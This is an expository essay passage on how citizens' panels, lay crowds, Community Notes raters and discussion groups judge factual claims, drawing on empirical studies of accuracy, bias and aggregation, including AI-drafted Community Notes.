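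The share of members who felt they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision fell from 90% in 2010 to 79% in 2012 and 71% in 2014. Gastil and colleagues suggest that a lack of neutral witnesses and more complex subjects may both have contributed. Only half of Oregon's food-labelling panel felt they had definitely learned enough, compared with 85% of Colorado's. The Oregon panel also wrote the least accurate of the nine statements, but it had been short of time and confused about the agenda, so the lack of neutral witnesses may not be the cause.

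In 2014, panels began letting advocates from both sides appear together and answer each other immediately, which probably helped.

Starting with the advocates' claims favors the side with better-prepared advocates. In the 2016 Arizona review, four of the five findings in the panel's joint section began as claims from the Yes campaign, and the members wrote the fifth. Gastil and colleagues consider the process fair because the No campaign had not supported its claims well. But a panel that sees only the advocates' attempt can't easily tell whether their case is weak or just poorly argued.

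*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) describes how hard it was to find witnesses for three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. The juries, with 47 members in total, met in 2013 and 2014 in towns with different experience of wind farms. Each jury spent one Saturday hearing evidence and another, two or three weeks later, deliberating. The plan was for the same five witnesses to address all three juries: one neutral, two in favour of wind farms and two against.

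The organisers approached 25 people and, after some substitutions, got seven witnesses. One sat on the project's own oversight board, because the organisers could find no one else. All three who spoke in favour worked for a renewable energy company or trade body. No women testified, although they had invited several. A similar project in Canada had to approach 34 people to get seven witnesses.

Asking witnesses to testify unpaid on Saturdays favours people with a stake in the outcome, who have more reason to volunteer. Balancing the two sides reduces this problem but doesn't ensure that the jury hears either side's best evidence. Jurors and other witnesses thought that even the neutral witness leaned to one side, and one witness pointed out that there was nobody to cross-examine him.

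No one checked the evidence in advance. The organisers asked the witnesses for their slides before the event, but none sent them. Few witnesses provided links to further material, and some made unsupported claims. In interviews, all the witnesses considered their own evidence sound and other witnesses' evidence unreliable. Three said the organisers should have screened the evidence.

The format limited what jurors could do about this. Most witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, then took questions for about 20. Jurors could email further questions, but no witnesses attended the second Saturday, when disagreements about the evidence were likely to come up. The jurors also had no session on how to assess evidence before they heard any. All the witnesses thought the for-and-against format was unsuitable, most of them because the subject had more than two sides.

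Jurors handled some subjects better than others. Witnesses who opposed wind farms talked about harm to health and wildlife, while those in favour presented no evidence on these effects apart from the benefits of limiting climate change, so one side's claims went largely unanswered, as in the asbestos trial. On the second Saturday, some jurors were still asking for clear, unbiased facts about health. Jurors questioned the economic evidence more closely and compared it with what they knew about their own area. This may be because they had heard both sides argue about economics, or because they knew more about electricity bills than about medical research.

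Letting jurors choose the witnesses would reduce the organisers' influence. In 2016, South Australia held two citizens' juries on nuclear policy. The first had 50 members, who chose witnesses from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry, and it heard 23 witnesses. The second had 350 members and a list of 200 people, including 40 added by the jurors, and it heard 31. By comparison, each Scottish jury heard five.

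Roberts and colleagues generally prefer this approach but note that, at the start, jurors may not know what to ask and may choose witnesses who agree with them. Organisers in the Australian state of Victoria had an oversight panel select the witnesses for the first day and let jurors select the rest. That seems a sensible compromise, since after the first day jurors know which questions remain unanswered.

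### Does learning show good judgement?

Organisers of citizens' panels often point to how much participants or readers learn. The largest study of such learning, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), combines experiments on 13 reviews in five US states, with 10,872 registered voters and 82 factual claims. The researchers randomly varied whether voters saw a panel's statement, then asked them whether claims were true or false and how confident they were.

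Voters who had seen a panel's statement chose the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for those who had not. The researchers also put the gain at about 10 percentage points, which doesn't match these figures. In a direct comparison, readers of the statement were right 50% of the time and readers of the state's official voter guide 44%. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. Of the 69 claims with enough responses to analyse separately, voters' accuracy clearly improved on 33 and fell on three, though the declines were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of claims tested.

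This is good evidence that a page written by ordinary citizens can inform other voters. But it measures what readers learned, not whether the panel was right, and more accurate statements did not always teach readers more. The accuracy check found no errors in the 2010 statement on prison sentences, yet it was the only one of the 13 that did not improve readers' average score. Oregon's food-labelling statement had the lowest accuracy score, but its readers' average score improved.

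Whether learning counts as a gain also depends on the answer key. Suppose a quiz asks how much of each dollar of a private casino's revenue would go to the lottery. Readers who learned "25 cents" from the panel would get a point if the researchers took the answer from the panel's statement, but not if they took it from the ballot measure itself.

Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023) report in *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics* that much of what participants learn comes from briefing materials and conversations with experts. They also note a common concern that organisers or sponsors could use expert evidence to manipulate a panel. If the briefing is biased, panel members who absorb it will still score higher when researchers quiz them on its contents.

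The bias need not involve any false statements. Suppose nine independent facts bear on a claim. Four of them each double the odds that the claim is true, and the other five each halve those odds. A judge who starts undecided and learns all nine should end up 33% confident in the claim. If the briefing includes only the four favourable facts, the same reasoning leads to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The judge has reasoned correctly from true facts, but is now much more likely to accept a claim that the full evidence counts against.

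Researchers in Denmark held a national assembly on whether to continue the country's mammography screening programme, which requires weighing the benefits of early detection against the harms of unnecessary treatment. They used a *Deliberative Poll*, which surveys citizens before and after they receive information and discuss it. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* reports that participants answered questions when they joined, after watching a video briefing, after deliberating, and a month later. This design can distinguish between what participants learned from the video and what changed during discussion.

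*Mammography screening* lists four measures the researchers used to judge the quality of participants' decisions: knowledge (13 questions about concepts and numbers), the ability to form an opinion, and the stability and consistency of opinions. Stable and consistent opinions are less likely to be guesses. But participants could do well on all four measures after watching and believing a one-sided video, because none of the measures tests whether the briefing was fair or whether participants would have noticed if it wasn't.

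A better test would give some of the panels a study with a planted flaw, as in the mock trials. Organisers of an official review could hardly do this, because voters rely on its findings. A research project such as the Scottish juries, whose conclusions did not feed into official decisions, could do it and tell the participants afterwards. If the panels given the flawed study learned as much as the other panels and trusted the study as firmly, their knowledge gains would not be evidence of good judgement.

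## Can crowds of laypeople match professional fact-checkers and scientists?

A citizens' panel produces a page of findings after several days of work, which is too little to show how often such panels are right. Researchers get far more data by having many people judge the same items separately, then combining their answers by average or vote. In such tests, crowds of laypeople come close to a professional fact-checker on ordinary news, and can do better if each person looks for evidence first. They do less well on stories only a day or two old, and volunteers tend to leave the hardest claims without a verdict.

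### Judging news from the headline

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople with three professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out as worth checking. The fact-checkers spent up to half an hour researching each article. The 1,128 laypeople, all Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each read only the headline and opening lines of 20 articles. Everyone rated the articles on seven qualities, such as accuracy and lack of bias, and the researchers averaged these into one score. The researchers then drew crowds of different sizes from the laypeople's ratings, balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

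The fact-checkers often disagreed. Their scores correlated at 0.62 on average, and all three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. When laypeople also saw the publisher's name, the average score from eight of them correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average from 22 correlated at 0.66. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small, balanced crowd agrees with fact-checkers about as well as they agree with each other.

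This comparison flatters the crowd a little. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that it scores the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker against just one other. An average contains less noise, so it is easier to agree with. If every pair of fact-checkers has correlation r, then another equally good fact-checker should have a correlation with the average of three of

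r / √((1 + 2r)/3).

If two fact-checkers' ratings correlate at 0.62, one fact-checker's ratings should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of three others. The crowd's ratings correlated at 0.66 with the average of three fact-checkers, which implies a correlation of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. An appendix to the original study confirms that the crowd did slightly worse than a fact-checker in a like-for-like comparison. This is still a good result for people who had read only a few lines and done no research.

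Given one article that most of the fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, a crowd of 26 laypeople who saw the publishers' names rated the first one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74% and 78% for the rest.

A crowd of 26 people with above-average political knowledge was not significantly more accurate than an unrestricted crowd of the same size. But selecting for knowledge roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, so its main benefit was saving money.

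### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Moderating with the Mob*. Each day for 39 days, they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and neither. About 90 American adults and a group of professional fact-checkers evaluated each article within 72 hours of publication. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct.

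Sanderson and Tucker, two of the researchers, report in *A Modest Ox* (2021) that crowds deciding by simple voting matched the fact-checkers' answer less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common answer 72.8% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that a fact-checker scored on the same subset of articles.

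Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons why their result differs from Allen's. Their articles all came from unreliable sites, while Allen's included mainstream ones. Their laypeople had the full article instead of the headline. And many of Allen's articles were months or years old, so the facts were well established before anyone rated the articles.

Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Resnick and colleagues report scores of 62% and 69%, and calculate that with only 135 articles, each score could easily be eight percentage points too high or too low.

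They also ran an experiment that helps separate the explanations. They collected 368 articles from both studies and had 54 laypeople judge each one under each of three conditions. The first group only read the article. The second had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found before judging, and the third reviewed links the searchers had submitted. Four journalists rated the same articles after doing their own research. The researchers scored every panel, lay or professional, by how well it predicted the ratings of one journalist outside the panel.

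| What the laypeople did before rating | Laypeople needed to match one journalist | To match two journalists | To match three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Searched for evidence themselves | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reviewed links found by others | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

Individual laypeople did equally well whether they searched for evidence themselves or used links other people had found. In larger panels, those who had searched for themselves did better, probably because everyone in the other group had seen the same few links and made correlated errors. The shared links brought liberals and conservatives closer together, but closer agreement between them did not necessarily mean closer agreement with the journalists.

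On the articles from unreliable sites that Godel's team had analysed, 19 of Resnick's laypeople were enough to outperform three journalists. So unreliable sources alone probably don't explain the weaker result. Timing looks more important, because Resnick's laypeople rated these articles weeks or months after publication, when a search could turn up an existing fact-check. The experiment can't show whether timing explains the difference, since these raters had also passed a test on the instructions and a short knowledge quiz. The search condition lost more people at that stage, which may have left it with more diligent raters.

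All three studies measure accuracy as agreement with journalists or fact-checkers, so when a crowd shares the professionals' mistakes, its wrong answers count as correct. Resnick and colleagues found that liberal laypeople agreed with the journalists more than conservatives did, but could not tell whether the liberals knew more or had the same biases as the journalists.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

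People's judgments of scientific findings can be checked against replication results, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. In a replication, other researchers repeat a study, usually with more participants, and see whether the effect appears again.

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. Their predictions were correct 59% of the time, and 67% when they were also told how strong the original study's evidence was. Jurors in the mock trials often remembered a study's methods without seeing why they mattered, but here someone had already assessed the strength of the evidence, and laypeople could use that assessment.

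Expert forecasters have done better on similar material. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments, some of which were among the 27 findings. Before the results came in, researchers bet on them in a prediction market, starting with $100 each. The final price of a study's shares served as the group's estimate of its chance of replicating. According to an account republished by The Living Library, the traders expected 63% of the studies to replicate, and 62% did. They also gave all 13 studies that replicated better odds than any of the eight that didn't, which a random ranking would do about once in 200,000 tries.

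The market's score and the laypeople's are not directly comparable. A market pools many traders' views into a ranking and lets traders learn from one another through the price, while the laypeople made yes-or-no predictions. The gap in scores therefore can't all be due to expertise.

The laypeople seem to have relied mainly on plausibility. In the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, Hoogeveen and her co-authors conclude that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. Anyone has some basis for doubting a surprising claim about how people behave. Judging by plausibility would work poorly in quantum physics, where many true claims sound absurd.

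### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Since 2021, the social network X (formerly Twitter) has run a crowd system, now called Community Notes, on live posts. Members write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other members rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, an approach known as *bridging*, because a simple average would let the larger political camp decide.

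The algorithm starts from all the ratings that members have given to all the notes. It models the rating that member u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the member's leniency. f_u represents the member's viewpoint and f_n the note's slant, and their product is positive if the two match and negative if they clash. i_n is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for leniency and viewpoint. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, and X displays the note publicly if i_n is above a threshold.

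The algorithm receives no information about members' politics, but it assigns similar values of f_u to members who tend to rate the same notes in the same way. In practice, people on the left mostly have negative values and people on the right mostly have positive ones (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

Suppose that μ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.4, all members are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and viewpoints are either −1 or +1. Two notes get 100 ratings each:

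| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Members at −1 who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Members at +1 who find it helpful | 2 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Overall share who find it helpful | 92% | 80% |
| Slant, f_n | −0.4 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 from the first group and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 from the second, matching the observed averages. Note A wins a plain vote, but X would display only note B.

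The real algorithm also penalises large values, so that a few ratings can't produce a high score. In a simplified version with the other terms fixed, n ratings that point to a helpfulness of 0.5 give a score of 0.5 × n/(n + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 5, ten ratings give 0.33 and 20 give 0.40. Li and Bakker note that this lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, however good they are. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a further filter that holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along ideological lines, even if most are positive.

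Bridging removes the correlated errors that members of the same political camp share, but not the mistakes that both camps make. If a fluent but wrong explanation of a vaccine study convinces the left and the right equally, the algorithm will give it a high score.

The algorithm adjusts for raters' viewpoints and leniency but does not measure how much they know. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, 2026) proposes giving more influence to raters whose past ratings were informative, even if those ratings disagreed with the consensus. This improved predictions on Community Notes data, but better predictions are not direct evidence that the notes would be more accurate.

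### Accuracy, speed and coverage

X's Community Notes seem to be mostly accurate. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. X's own team cites the study in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, are more critical. They put health notes that members had rated helpful through a three-stage check by AI models, and only 73% passed. They conclude that members often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. The gap between the two figures overstates how much the findings differ, because an accurate note could fail the AI check by exaggerating what its source says or by not helping the reader. The AI models may also have made mistakes.

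Most notes never reach the public. Of the 30,791 health notes that Wu and colleagues studied, 87.9% never got enough ratings for a verdict. The verdicts that did come were slow, with a median delay of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours until members reached a decision. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites an estimate that notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while those attached after 47 hours have almost no effect.

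Wack and colleagues took about 2,250 vaccine posts for which members had proposed notes, and asked 382 other people how hard the claims would be to check. The harder a claim seemed, the less likely it was that any note on it became public. The researchers attribute this to volunteers avoiding notes that take effort to evaluate. If so, a high accuracy rate among public notes partly reflects which claims the volunteers chose to deal with, a choice that paid raters and jurors don't have.

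### When AI writes the notes

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose Community Notes, while people still rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended this arrangement, and also recommended using the ratings to train the AI. X's system is one of the largest cases so far of laypeople judging the factual claims of AI systems.

The AI writers soon outperformed most human ones by the system's own standard. The R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes proposed up to March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

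Display rates give only a rough comparison of AI and human writers, because the two choose different posts. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. People in the political centre rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller towards both extremes, especially on the right. When the researchers counted only ratings from members who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher for helpfulness, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

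Members could attach labels to their ratings to give their reasons. They praised the AI notes more often for good sources and neutral language, but critics of a note labelled it "incorrect" about as often whether AI or a person had written it (24.0% and 22.6%, a difference that could be due to chance). Critics more often called the AI notes unnecessary, for example when the AI had corrected a joke. So members preferred the AI notes without finding fewer errors in them. Their preference for the AI's sources has some independent support, because a media-rating organisation gave the news outlets that the AI cited higher marks for factual reporting than those that people cited.

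Unlike Li and Bakker's writer, X's own Community Writer learns from the ratings of individual notes. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes on display. Miller and colleagues explain how it works. Two AI models each draft up to three notes, and X has trained one of the models on what members found helpful in the past. One program picks the draft most likely to win approval, and others reject those likely to fail. After a note goes up for rating, another program checks the votes every minute and can withdraw the note after as few as three.

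This makes good use of the volunteers' time, since the Community Writer takes up only 22% of all ratings. It also means the public sees notes from a source that has adapted to the people who rate it. Every stage selects notes that members are expected to approve, which helps accuracy to the extent that members can recognise accurate notes, but otherwise favours persuasive errors. Miller and colleagues report members' ratings of the notes but not how many notes were true, and the *JAMA* figure of 97% dates from before AI systems could propose notes. Experts could check a random sample of the new notes to see whether accuracy has kept up with approval.

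### What changes when the expertise gap is wider

The gap between laypeople and fact-checkers is fairly small. Allen's fact-checkers had half an hour and an internet connection, and much of their advantage over the crowd came from using both. This is why Resnick's laypeople could close the gap by searching. The evidence was available in ordinary language, and people who found it could usually see what it implied.

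Technical subjects already make the last of these conditions harder to meet. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of scientists. Searching would help even less if an AI system made a claim that was new to everyone, such as a step in an original proof, because no published source would confirm or refute it and a layperson would have only the system's own explanation to judge it by.

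The sources in the news studies also weren't trying to fool these particular judges. Sanderson and Tucker point out that false news is meant to deceive, unlike the ox whose weight a crowd guessed in Francis Galton's contest. But the people who invent news stories write for readers in general and never saw the panels' ratings. Resnick and colleagues warn that if platforms relied on crowds, propagandists could plant "corroborating" pages for the raters to find. Searching made the lay panels as good as three journalists, so planted pages would undermine their main strength and could mislead many members at once.

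## Should judges vote separately or talk first?

The laypeople who rated news articles worked alone, while jurors and members of citizens' panels talk before they decide. Votes and averages work best when opinions are diverse and independent, and discussion tends to make them less so. Yet Mercier and Claidière point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser* that discussion in small groups has also made people's individual answers more accurate. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether a member with the right answer can prove it to the others and whether members share information that only they have.

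### When the truth wins

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called a problem *demonstrable* if a group member who has solved it can show the others that the solution is right. In 1986, he and Alan Ellis listed four conditions for this. The group must agree on a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, that determines what counts as a solution, and it must have enough information. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer. The member who has the right answer must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

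If all four conditions hold, one correct member is enough for the group to reach the right answer, a pattern Laughlin called "truth wins". On matters of taste or judgment, where no answer can be proved, groups mostly adopt the view that the majority held at the start. Many factual questions fall in between, and on these a correct member needs support from at least one other member to persuade the group.

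The best-known example of a demonstrable problem is a puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? The answer is E and 7, since an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people pick the 4, but nothing behind it could break the rule. The correct answer is hard to deny once somebody explains it.

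About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70% to 80% solved it. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

These results are far better than voting could achieve. If each of five people has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, a majority will have the right answer less than 1% of the time. If a correct member always convinced the rest, the group would succeed 41% of the time, which is how often at least one member has the answer. Moshman and Geil's groups did even better, which suggests that some groups worked out an answer no member had at the start.

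This can work even when members' interests conflict. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion of Wason's puzzle with competitive auctions. Participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups did and applied some of it to new problems. The researchers attributed the learning to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs. A panel judging an unsettled claim can also pool information, but it gets no such feedback.

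With the earlier question about Pennsylvania's capital, by contrast, a member who knows the answer can't prove it without a reference book, so the others have to decide whether to trust her. In *Belief diffusion in social networks* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2015), participants could revise their answers after seeing only a summary of their neighbours' choices. Even so, how their answers changed depended strongly on whether the question was logical or factual.

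When nobody can prove their answer, talking before a yes-or-no vote can also destroy useful information. In the earlier example, 14 judges who were each right 70% of the time split 8–6, and the majority was 84.5% likely to be right. If the six give in during discussion because they are outnumbered, the verdict stays the same but the vote becomes 14–0. Someone who treated those votes as independent would be more than 99.99% confident in the verdict.

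### Facts that only one member knows

Unlike voting, discussion can also bring together facts that different members hold. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups do this. They had groups of students choose a student president from several candidates, and gave each member only part of the information, divided so that the best candidate looked worse to every member than he would have to someone who knew everything. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*.

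*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates:

| | Known to all three judges | Known to each judge alone | What one judge sees | The full picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 3 weaknesses | 2 strengths | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Candidate B | 3 strengths | 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

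If all the facts are equally important, A is clearly better, but each judge has good reason to prefer B, so a secret ballot would go 3–0 to B. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a similar case in which three people all know the same two incriminating facts about a suspect, and each also knows a different exonerating one. Each would vote guilty, although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. Giving more weight to confident members' votes doesn't help, because none of them has good reason to be confident that the suspect is innocent.

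Groups could solve these problems by listing everything they know, but they usually don't. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that, in this meta-analysis, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The meta-analysis also found that groups mentioned more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

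Groups discuss shared facts more partly because more members can bring them up. Suppose each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know will come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), while a fact that only one knows will come up 40% of the time. With six members, the figures are 95% and 40%. This fits the finding that larger groups talk for longer and cover more of the shared information, but don't necessarily bring up more unshared facts or decide better. Members also repeat shared facts more often, and people tend not to correct for having heard the same thing twice.

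Almost half of all groups would fail even if their members exchanged all the relevant facts, according to *Beyond group level*, which describes two experiments that separated the exchange of information from how individuals use it. These groups would fail because people who have already formed a preference judge new facts in light of that preference. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, therefore distinguish between how groups discuss information and how they process it. In their model, both have to be intensive and unbiased.

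### Three experiments on social influence

Most claims are less clear-cut than Wason's puzzle, and researchers disagree about what happens when people learn each other's views about such claims. Much of the dispute is about numerical estimates.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and could not discuss the questions. They answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

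When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's average became only slightly more accurate, if at all. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. These students still became more confident in their answers than students who hadn't seen other people's estimates.

Lorenz and colleagues interpret this with an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

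squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. The average guess is 110, so its squared error is 100. The individuals' average squared error is 1,500, and the variance of their guesses is 1,400. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 90, 105 and 135. Their average squared error falls to 450 and the variance to 350, but the average guess is still 110. If everyone instead moves nine-tenths of the way, the guesses become 106, 109 and 115, which are close together but all above the true value.

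The identity also shows that the study's title is somewhat too pessimistic. If variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average, and a later reanalysis of the data confirmed that they had. This improvement helps people who have to act on their own estimates, but not someone who already has everyone's first estimates.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger experiment in 2017, with 1,040 people in 26 online networks of 40 and another 320 who worked alone. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of calories in a meal. People in the networks saw the average estimate of their direct contacts and could revise their own twice. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in the other half one person had far more than the rest.

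In the networks where everyone was equally connected, the spread of the estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. But the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%, and the average individual's error fell by 23%. The group improved because the people who started out more accurate tended to revise less, so they pulled the others towards them. In the networks with one dominant member, the group's average improved if that person's first estimate was on the same side of it as the true answer, and got worse otherwise. Becker and colleagues concluded that the Zurich experiment had been too small to detect the improvement.

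*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested group discussion at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. First, 5,180 audience members had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

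The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On questions the groups had not discussed, revising their answers reduced the error of crowds' averages by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. The main results come from the 280 groups with complete answer sheets, out of a possible 946. But in a later laboratory experiment, four groups of students were also more accurate than the average of the entire original audience.

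Twenty people in four discussion groups can beat 1,400 people guessing separately because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. Suppose individuals guess 30 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 60 metres. The typical error of a large crowd's average will stay near 30 metres even if more people join. If discussion reduces the shared error to 10 metres, and group answers have a standard deviation of 40 metres, the average of four independent groups has a typical error of √(10² + 40²/4), or about 22 metres. A single group's typical error would be about 41 metres, which is worse than the crowd's.

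In Buenos Aires, discussion made answers within each group more alike but made the groups' averages differ more. Averaging revised answers from people in different groups therefore gave 26% less error than averaging the same number from people who had talked together. Averaging five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than averaging the entire audience's first answers.

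### What reconciles the results

One difference between the experiments is that people in Zurich and in the online networks exchanged only numbers, while people in Buenos Aires could give reasons. When the laboratory groups rated how they had reached agreement, "We shared arguments and reasoned together" averaged 7.7 out of 10, the highest of any description. The groups in the auditorium also did better than seven simple rules for combining members' first answers, including the median and a confidence-weighted average.

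Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) recorded the online chatroom conversations of 125 groups of four, because people's own accounts of how they reasoned are weak evidence (*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*). Some groups pooled their first guesses, while others broke the problem into parts, for example by estimating the Eiffel Tower's height as about 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each. The more a group broke the problem into parts, the smaller its error tended to be, though the correlation was weak (−0.20).

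The researchers then told 30 groups to break the problems into parts and 30 others to pool their guesses. The groups that broke the problems into parts made modestly smaller errors (0.26 standard deviations, p = .04). In a third experiment, people who used this method in groups improved more than people who used it alone.

Laughlin's idea applies to this dispute because breaking up the problem makes part of it demonstrable. Nobody in the room can prove the height of the Eiffel Tower, but members can check whether 3.5 metres is a sensible height for a storey and correct it if it isn't.

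Open discussion can also give a few people much more influence than the rest, which helps only if they pull the group towards the truth. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls this concentration of influence, or centralisation, the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses it to explain why discussion sometimes beats exchanging numbers and sometimes does worse. In laboratory experiments, Agranov found that networks with one central member often did poorly even when most people's private information was accurate.

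Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, object that equal influence is not always best. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that centralised influence helped when a few first estimates were extremely high. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already argued from a mathematical model that social influence cannot be called good or bad in general, because its effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start.

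A dominant member can help when one guess is far off. Suppose the true value is 200 and five people guess 100, 150, 200, 250 and 2,000, for an average of 540. Now suppose one of them, chosen at random, dominates, so that their guess counts for a third of the group's answer and the average counts for the rest. The answer moves closer to 200 if the dominant person is any of the four who didn't guess 2,000. If it is the fifth, the answer rises to 1,027, and the average error over all five cases stays at 340.

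Almaatouq and colleagues' model measures only how often centralisation helps, although in their data centralisation also made the errors smaller. Still, a panel that collects its members' estimates separately can deal with extreme guesses more safely by taking the median, which is 200 in this example. Lorenz and colleagues likewise got much better results from the geometric mean than from the ordinary average.

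The reanalysis also treats any group that has interacted as more centralised than one that hasn't, so it can't fully separate the effect of a dominant member from the effect of learning something new.

Participants in all of these experiments estimated numbers, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to questions with a fixed set of answers. An estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low, but each wrong vote to accept a claim pushes the panel toward the same mistake. The results on Wason's puzzle and hidden profiles are therefore stronger evidence about panels that accept or reject claims than the results on estimates.

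### How to organise the discussion

The experiments support a procedure in which judges write down their views alone, talk in several small groups, and then vote again alone.

Recording private verdicts first preserves the independent votes in case the discussion goes wrong. But a judge who has committed to a verdict may resist new facts, as people did in the hidden-profile experiments. A panel could reduce this risk by asking judges to write down what they know and what they doubt before they choose a side. The group would then have a list of facts to discuss, including those that only one member knows.

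If judges see each other's first answers, they should probably see all of them and not just the average. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* found that people follow others substantially more when they see the average estimate than when they see every individual estimate. An average also hides how much the others disagree.

Groups don't have to aim for agreement. In Buenos Aires, groups could report that they had not reached a consensus, and people's private answers after the discussion were more accurate overall than their groups' agreed answers. A final private vote lets members use what they have learned without having to go along with the group, and it shows how many remain unconvinced.

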